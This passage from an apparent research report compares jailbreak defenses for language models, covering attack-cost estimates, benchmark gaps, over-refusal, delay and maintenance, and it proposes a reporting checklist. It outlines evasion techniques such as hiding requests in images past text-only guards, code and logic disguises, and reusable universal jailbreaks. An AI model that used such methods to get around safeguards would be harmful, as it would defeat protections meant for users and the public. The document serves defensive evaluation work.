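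$$\text{cost} \approx \text{price per attempt} \times \text{attempts per candidate} \times \text{candidates tried}$$

with a correction for jailbreaks that are near-copies of each other.

In July 2026 the estimate was about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so for those models they give a lower bound of about $14,200 in each domain. If a universal jailbreak exists, they are 95% confident that this attacker would have to spend at least that much. They give the same bound for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in biology, where the random search also found none. The bound therefore depends on how much the researchers searched, and can't show which of these models is harder to break.

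The dollar amounts also depend on the attacker's method. Without the quick first test, the median cost across domains rises from $164 to $925 for Grok 4.5 and from $393 to about $3,300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The ranking of the models is more trustworthy than the dollar amounts because it stayed the same under every setting Timm and colleagues tried.

The estimates are too low for a beginner because they assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools. They also leave out attacks that adapt to the model's responses, and such attacks might find a jailbreak for less money. The formula includes the price per attempt, so a company that doubled its prices would appear twice as secure without changing its defense.

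A cost to the attacker changes how many people attack and how often they succeed, so it shouldn't be added to the expected-cost formula as a separate term. A fraudster who expects to earn $200 might give up if a jailbreak costs $278 to find. But a universal jailbreak can be reused, and if 1,000 people split the cost, each pays about 28 cents. The price of finding the jailbreak is therefore a poor predictor of how many attacks follow, unless the provider detects and blocks it quickly.

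## What published defenses report, and proposed minimum standards

A composite score or an expected cost can include only what someone has measured. Researchers who publish a jailbreak defense nearly always report how well it stops attacks, but they differ widely in which costs they report and how they measure them.

### The refusal check in JailbreakBench

In 2024, JailbreakBench was an early attempt to standardize how researchers test attacks and defenses. Chao and colleagues included five defenses, among them SmoothLLM, a perplexity filter and Erase-and-Check, which deletes up to 20 tokens from a prompt and has Llama Guard check the rest. They tested these with prompts that attacks had already produced against the undefended models. The strongest attack succeeded on 89% of goals against undefended Vicuna, 88% with the perplexity filter, 68% with SmoothLLM and 24% with Erase-and-Check.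 Chao and colleagues described such figures as a lower bound, because an attack designed against the defense could succeed more often.

JailbreakBench tested whether defenses blocked too much by sending 100 harmless requests to Vicuna and Llama 2. Without a defense, Vicuna refused 9% and Llama 2 more than 60%, and the defenses didn't raise either rate substantially. The paper describes this test as a sanity check and recommends fuller tests of usefulness, such as MMLU. It would also flag any model or defense that refused more than 90% of the harmless requests. This threshold catches only extreme cases, since a defense that raised Vicuna's refusal rate from 9% to 89% would not be flagged.

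Chao and colleagues' only comment on delay is a warning that some defenses make answers substantially slower. The leaderboard pictured in their paper has a column for the average number of queries an attacker needs, but none for refusals or delay.

Newer benchmarks, such as Wang and colleagues' comparison of 13 guard configurations and the CASCADE study of combined defenses, measure more of the costs, but not maintenance.

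### Four defenses from 2026

Developers of new defenses decide for themselves what to measure. The table below covers four defenses published in 2026 that work in very different ways. The entries come from a reading of the papers, not from a published survey, and four papers are too few to estimate how common each reporting gap is.

DoubtProbe, by Yin and colleagues, has a language model break a prompt into parts, rebuild it from those parts alone and compare the result with the original. A hidden request tends to get lost in the rebuilding, so a mismatch can reveal it. A separate check judges the original prompt directly. TERM, by Dang and colleagues, tracks how widely a model spreads its attention as it writes. If the attention is spread more widely than it was while the model read the prompt, TERM weakens or reverses one layer's contribution.

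In *AlcaTRAz*, Reš, Kaška and colleagues (2026) describe a defense that inserts punctuation marks at chosen points in every prompt. They found the insertion rule by genetic programming, which repeatedly combines and alters the best candidates. Capability-Routed Guard, by Liu and colleagues, uses a smaller model to analyze each request and audit the answer.

| | DoubtProbe | TERM | AlcaTRAz | Capability-Routed Guard |
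|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack results | Average ASR 3.3% | 1.6–10.7% of attacks succeed, depending on the model | Average harm score 4.48 out of 10 (6.65 undefended) | ASR of 15% or less for each attack |
| Adaptive attacks | Three, with ASRs of 4%, 10% and 22% | None | None | One, with no rise in ASR |
| Harmless requests refused | 2.2% on AlpacaEval, 1.6% on OR-Bench-style prompts | 0.6–6.8%, averaged over XSTest and OKTest | No refusal rate | 8.8–12.0% on XSTest, 1.3–2.5% on MT-Bench |
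| Answer quality | Not measured | AlpacaEval, GSM8K and MMLU | Average score on 1,120 everyday questions | Average score on XSTest and MT-Bench |
| Delay | 5% more, from ten prompts | Writes at 94.3% of normal speed | Not measured | Only for attacks it stopped |
| Compute or memory | No figure | No separate figure | No figure | No figure |
| Maintenance | No figure | No figure | Rule may need to evolve again, no figure | No figure |

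None of the four defenses has a direct figure for maintenance, and the closest to a compute figure is TERM's writing speed. The lack of a quality figure matters less for DoubtProbe, because it either blocks a request or releases the model's answer unchanged. TERM, AlcaTRAz and Capability-Routed Guard can all change the answers that get through, so their developers need to measure quality.

### Attacks and test prompts

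DoubtProbe's 3.3% ASR is an average over nine sets of fixed prompts. About five-sixths of it comes from one set, the DAN role-play prompts, which had an ASR of 24.9%. Yin and colleagues also ran attacks that could adjust to the defense. The most successful, which evolves its prompts over many rounds, reached an ASR of 22%. The PAIR attack had an ASR of 4.9% with prompts recorded earlier and 10% when run live against DoubtProbe.

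Liu and colleagues gave their attacker full knowledge of the defense's instructions. More of the attacker's requests got past the first check, but the final audit caught them. This result is encouraging, but Liu and colleagues adapted only one of their five attacks this way, so the other four might also improve if adapted.

Dang et al. and Reš et al. both leave adaptive attacks to future work. Reš et al. explicitly claim no robustness against them, and note that their success rates against SmoothLLM and perplexity filters are mostly above 95%. Their defense, AlcaTRAz, alters characters much as SmoothLLM does, so an adaptive test would probably be the most informative addition to their paper.

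Test prompts can resemble the prompts that shaped a defense. Reš and colleagues kept the harmful requests for training and testing separate, but used the same 22 attack methods and the same judge for both. Dang and colleagues varied TERM's settings in several experiments, and the setting they adopted had the lowest or joint-lowest refusal rate on XSTest in each one. If they chose the settings for that reason, the published XSTest rates are probably too favorable.

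### Refusals and answer quality

The results for Capability-Routed Guard also show why readers need the undefended refusal rate. Adding the defense raised refusals on XSTest prompts from 11.4% to 12.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.8% to 8.8% for o4-mini. The increase was only 0.6 percentage points for Gemini, compared with 4 points for o4-mini, even though Gemini's defended rate was higher.

Even the difference between the two rates can understate how many prompts changed outcome. Dang and colleagues followed individual prompts on Qwen3-14B. With TERM, the model newly answered 1.6% of the harmless prompts and newly refused 6.0%. Refusals rose by a net 4.4 points, but about 42 of the 550 prompts changed outcome. Of the harmful prompts, TERM stopped 15.9% that had worked before and let through 8.6% that had failed. A provider that tested TERM only by its average would miss these newly successful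 attacks.

AlcaTRAz reports no refusal rate. A judge model scored its answers to harmless questions from Quora, and the average fell from 8.62 to 8.35 out of 10. The drop could mean that all the answers got slightly worse or that about 3% of them disappeared entirely, and users would experience these very differently. The questions were also short and ordinary. Reš and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test code or long answers, where stray punctuation could plausibly do more damage.

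A paper that reports only one test of quality can miss damage caused by a defense. On AlpacaEval, a judge preferred answers from Qwen2.5-7B defended with TERM to those from the undefended model 51.9% of the time, which suggests no loss. MMLU scores also barely changed. But on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, accuracy fell from 91.1% to 87.3%, or about 50 more wrong answers out of 1,319.

Liu and colleagues report slightly higher answer scores with Capability-Routed Guard than without it. An average over all requests could easily hide a loss on the ambiguous ones, where the defense limits the model's reasoning (to 1,024 tokens on Gemini). Separate scores for ambiguous requests would be more useful. Readers also need to know which prompts a paper used. Liu and colleagues describe MT-Bench as a test of conversation, but they cite a time-series benchmark of the same name, probably by mistake.

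### Costs that readers can partly work out

DoubtProbe's 5% delay comes from timing five ordinary and five harmful prompts three times each, with no other traffic. The main results don't separate the two kinds of prompt, so blocked requests may affect the single figure given for each defense. Yin and colleagues ran most defenses on their own server but used an outside service for Llama Guard, so some of the 33 to 50% delay they report for its three versions may be network time.

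Despite the short delay, these defenses also use a good deal of computation. For each request, DoubtProbe calls a language model to break up the prompt, rebuild it, compare the versions and judge the original. In the main tests, that model had 72 billion parameters, as many as the model it protected. Capability-Routed Guard calls its smaller model at least twice before it passes a request on, and again for the audit.

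TERM makes no extra calls, but it generates text at 94.3% of normal speed, so each token takes about 6% longer. AlcaTRAz doesn't need a second model either, but its rules allow the inserted punctuation to lengthen a prompt by up to 60%. Long prompts probably grow by much less, because AlcaTRAz inserts characters at a limited number of places.

Maintenance is the largest gap, though the AlcaTRAz paper gives enough detail for an estimate. Its search tested 50 candidate rules on 230 prompts in each of 105 rounds:

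$$50 \times 230 \times 105 \approx 1.2 \text{ million model responses}$$

A judge then had to score each response. Reš and colleagues say the rule may need to evolve again as attacks change, and a full repeat would cost about as much as the first search. A provider with a large model might find this expensive, but could run the search on a smaller one.

Changing the model that does the checking is one maintenance problem for DoubtProbe. When Yin and colleagues replaced Qwen2.5-72B with Llama-3.1-70B throughout the system, wrongful refusals on AlpacaEval rose from 2.2% to 6.8%. Very few came from the new model itself, which refused 0.3% of prompts without the defense. After such a change, a provider would have to repeat the tests on harmless prompts and perhaps rewrite the defense's instructions.

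Developers can supply maintenance figures, as Sangfor's researchers did for the hours that updates take.

### One guard, three verdicts

New defenses usually compare well with older ones, which the new defense's developers set up and tested themselves. Results for Llama Guard show how unreliable these comparisons can be. Liu and colleagues found that version 3 raised XSTest refusals by only 2.6 percentage points on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.2 points on o4-mini. Yin and colleagues found that the same version caused 83% of ordinary AlpacaEval instructions to be refused. In tests by Reš and colleagues, Llama Guard lowered the average score for answers to harmless questions from 8.62 to 1.10.

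XSTest prompts should be harder for a guard than AlpacaEval prompts, so the extreme results probably reflect how the researchers set up the guard, as with SmoothLLM. Reš and colleagues warn that their results may depend on thresholds and implementation, and they leave an analysis of the refused questions to later work.

Errors like these make the new defense look better. Before publishing, researchers could check that an older defense lets through a few dozen ordinary questions, and ask its developers about any result that differs greatly from the published one.

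### How much of the refusing a guard does

Papers usually credit a defense with every refusal, including those by the model behind it. In August 2026, *0%, 45%, or 99%* showed that researchers can separate the guard's blocks from the model's refusals with data they already have. When a guard blocks a request, the system returns a fixed message and never calls the model. Researchers can count those messages exactly, then use a judge to count refusals among the other answers. If the guard blocks $B$ prompts and the model refuses $R$ of the rest, the guard's share of the refusals is

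$$\frac{B}{B+R}$$

The researchers placed WildGuard, a guard that reads only text, in front of two open models that can also read images. They used 100 harmful requests, disguised as code to complete or as formal logic, and varied what the guard could read.

| What the guard read | Guard's blocks | Model's refusals | Guard's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A placeholder, with the request in an image | 0 | All | 0% |
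| The disguised request, as the attacker sent it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The plain request behind the disguise | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

An attacker can cause the 0% result by putting the request in an image. In a separate test on another model, WildGuard blocked all 100 undisguised harmful requests as text and none as images. It also blocked none of 200 harmless requests shown as images. A paper could truthfully report a 0% false positive rate on those images, but the rate is 0% only because the guard didn't receive any of them.

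This matters more for some models than for others. On Pixtral-12B, which answers many such requests, image attacks succeeded 60% of the time without a guard, 59% and 61% with two text-only guards, and 2% with a guard that can read images.

The 99% result can't occur in real use, because no attacker sends the guard an undisguised copy of the request. It can occur by accident in a test if the test set stores the plain request next to the disguised one and the software passes the plain one to the defense. With WildGuard, this error cut the measured attack success rate from 25–48% to 1%.

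The error doesn't affect all defenses equally. ECSO, which can describe an attached image in words and answer from that description, appeared to lower one model's ASR by 63 percentage points. With the text an attacker would send, the drop was 3 points and not statistically significant. SemanticSmooth, which answers several paraphrases of the prompt and chooses among the answers by vote, did about equally well with either text. The researchers examined four other sets of test software and a benchmark, and found that some stored both texts together. They found no other published result inflated by the error, so it is a known risk that hasn't been shown to be a problem across the field.

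The guard's share can also overstate how much harm it prevents. On InternVL3-8B with the code disguise, the guard blocked 28 prompts, but the ASR fell only from 57% to 48%, so about 19 of the 28 would probably have failed anyway. A provider needs the undefended result as well as the split to measure what a guard adds. For harmless requests, the provider can use the split to decide whether to retune the guard or retrain the model.

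### What AI companies disclose

AI companies can easily count how often their own guards block requests, but outsiders have to infer it. *0%, 45%, or 99%* cites work by Hackett and Garraghan, who used status codes, response times and wording to distinguish guard blocks from model refusals quite accurately. Their method still doesn't give the block rate on real traffic. A company's built-in filter can also interfere with tests of other defenses. In the same study, Anthropic's filter kept the success rate of attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 near zero even without an added defense, so the researchers couldn't measure whether adding one helped.

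Anthropic has published figures for several costs, but in different places and units. It described its updates to Fable 5's filters mainly with percentage reductions. These show that a filter has improved, but a biologist choosing a model needs to know how many biology questions the filter still reroutes.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute percentages have different baselines, and Google's study of probes for Gemini compares only its own designs, so readers can't tell from the published figures which company's safeguards have the lowest overhead. It would be much more useful if every company included one page in each system card reporting the same measures in the same units.

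### Proposed standards

Timm and colleagues propose a Minimal Standard for Safeguards alongside the leaderboard that estimates the price of a jailbreak. To meet it, a model must reliably resist well-known types of jailbreak when someone asks for help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. The standard covers 67 techniques, which combine into more than 100 million possible jailbreaks. Timm and colleagues tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 chosen by an expert.

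Random search found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The expert's combinations included 385 for Grok 4.5 and 231 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Neither method found any for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

The 75% threshold for a universal jailbreak may be harder to reach than it looks, which makes the standard easier to pass. Compared with human labels, the automated judges missed 23.6% of successful answers and wrongly counted 2.3% of unsuccessful ones. If those rates applied to every jailbreak, one that truly worked 90% of the time would score

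$$0.764 \times 0.90 + 0.023 \times 0.10 \approx 0.69$$

and wouldn't count as universal. A jailbreak would need a true success rate of about 98% to score 75%. The judges probably miss fewer answers when a jailbreak works very well, since hundreds did pass the threshold, but some strong jailbreaks may have gone uncounted.

Like the cost estimates, the July 2026 version of the standard leaves out adaptive attacks. Timm and colleagues say that a model that fails lacks protections other companies already use, but that passing doesn't guarantee security. That seems a reasonable aim for a minimum standard.

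However, the standard does not limit how much a defense can inconvenience users, so a model that refused everything would pass. Timm and colleagues recommend that companies screen prompts, reasoning and answers. Each added check could increase delay, compute and over-refusal, and companies get no credit under the standard for keeping these low. Companies would find it harder to pass by blocking whole subjects if the standard also set a maximum refusal rate on a public set of harmless requests about chemistry, biology and computer security.

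For fairness, CASCADE (Luo and Han) gives every attack of the same type the same maximum number of queries. It also sends the plain harmful requests under the same limit. They are a valuable baseline because some old attacks now succeed less often than the requests alone. On GPT-4o, three role-play jailbreaks never succeeded, while the plain requests succeeded for 7% of goals. A defense that did nothing would therefore look perfect on GPT-4o if it were tested only against those jailbreaks.

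Luo and Han also drop defenses that score poorly on AlpacaEval before testing against attacks, then weigh ASR reduction, answer quality and memory. They keep the four best configurations in each group. This kind of ranking can keep a bad defense if the others in its group are worse, or drop a good one from a strong group. A provider might prefer a fixed limit, such as a win-rate drop of at most two points.

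| Cost | JailbreakBench | Minimal Standard | CASCADE's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-refusal | 100 requests, as a sanity check | Not covered | Only through AlpacaEval |
| Answer quality | Recommends separate tests | Not covered | AlpacaEval |
| Delay | Warning only | Not covered | Not used to choose defenses |
| Compute or memory | Not covered | Not covered | Memory |
| Maintenance | Not covered | Retests of new models | Not covered |

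The retests measure what maintenance achieves but not what it costs. The expert's combinations produced 10 universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but in the other four domains the number stayed about the same or rose. A company that announced only the biology result would mislead readers about its progress.

### A reporting checklist

A paper or system card could fill most of these gaps in about a page by reporting:

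1. The ASR with and without the defense, the number of tries per goal, the judge's error rates, and the result of at least one adaptive attack.
2. The exact text or images that the defense received during the tests.
3. Blocks by the defense and refusals by the model as separate counts, for both harmful and harmless requests.
4. Refusals on ordinary and on suspicious-looking harmless requests, with and without the defense, including how many prompts changed in each direction.
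5. Answer quality on prompts that the model answered both times, with at least one test that requires several steps of reasoning.
6. Delay on harmless requests that passed, as a median and a 99th percentile, with the hardware, traffic and answer lengths.
7. Extra model calls, tokens and memory per request, and the size of the protected model.
8. What has to be redone after a new attack or a model update, and the staff hours and computation that the last update took.
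9. Which prompts and attacks the developers used to build or tune the defense.

If developers haven't measured something, they should say so. Reš and colleagues state that they claim no robustness to adaptive attacks, which is more useful than saying nothing because a buyer then knows what to test.

### Objections to fuller reporting

Companies can't publish their users' conversations, but they can publish a refusal rate, as Anthropic has already done for live traffic. Deciding how many of the refused requests were harmless is harder, because someone has to read them or trust a model to do so. Companies could check a small sample under their normal privacy rules and publish the sample size. They could also report their refusal rate on a public dataset such as WildChat. It won't match the rate on their own traffic, but outsiders can compare it across companies.

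Differences in hardware make delay hard to compare, but publishing the times with and without the defense lets readers calculate the difference and the ratio. The number of extra calls and tokens doesn't depend on the hardware, so even a team with an unusual server can report comparable counts.

A more serious worry is that detailed figures could help attackers. A very low block rate on one narrow subject might lead them to a weak filter. Companies can reduce that risk by publishing figures only for broad subject groups and giving the details to a trusted evaluator. Overall delay is less sensitive, since anyone with access to the system can time its answers.

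Researchers disagree about how much to publish on attacks. Chao and colleagues released working jailbreak prompts after sharing them with leading AI companies, arguing that most attack methods were already public and that the prompts could help train safer models. Timm and colleagues published shortened examples and sent the full transcripts only to the affected companies. Most of the checklist can be reported without publishing attack prompts or transcripts, because it covers harmless requests, speed and labor.

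The basic checks on harmless prompts add little to the testing researchers already do with attacks. Reš and colleagues scored about 849,000 answers to harmful prompts for each defense they tested. Running XSTest's 250 harmless prompts on all 33 of their models would have added 8,250 answers, or about 1%. Separating the guard's blocks from the model's refusals requires no new answers from the protected model. Small teams may not be able to afford the other measurements, since an adaptive attack can be expensive and measuring maintenance takes months.
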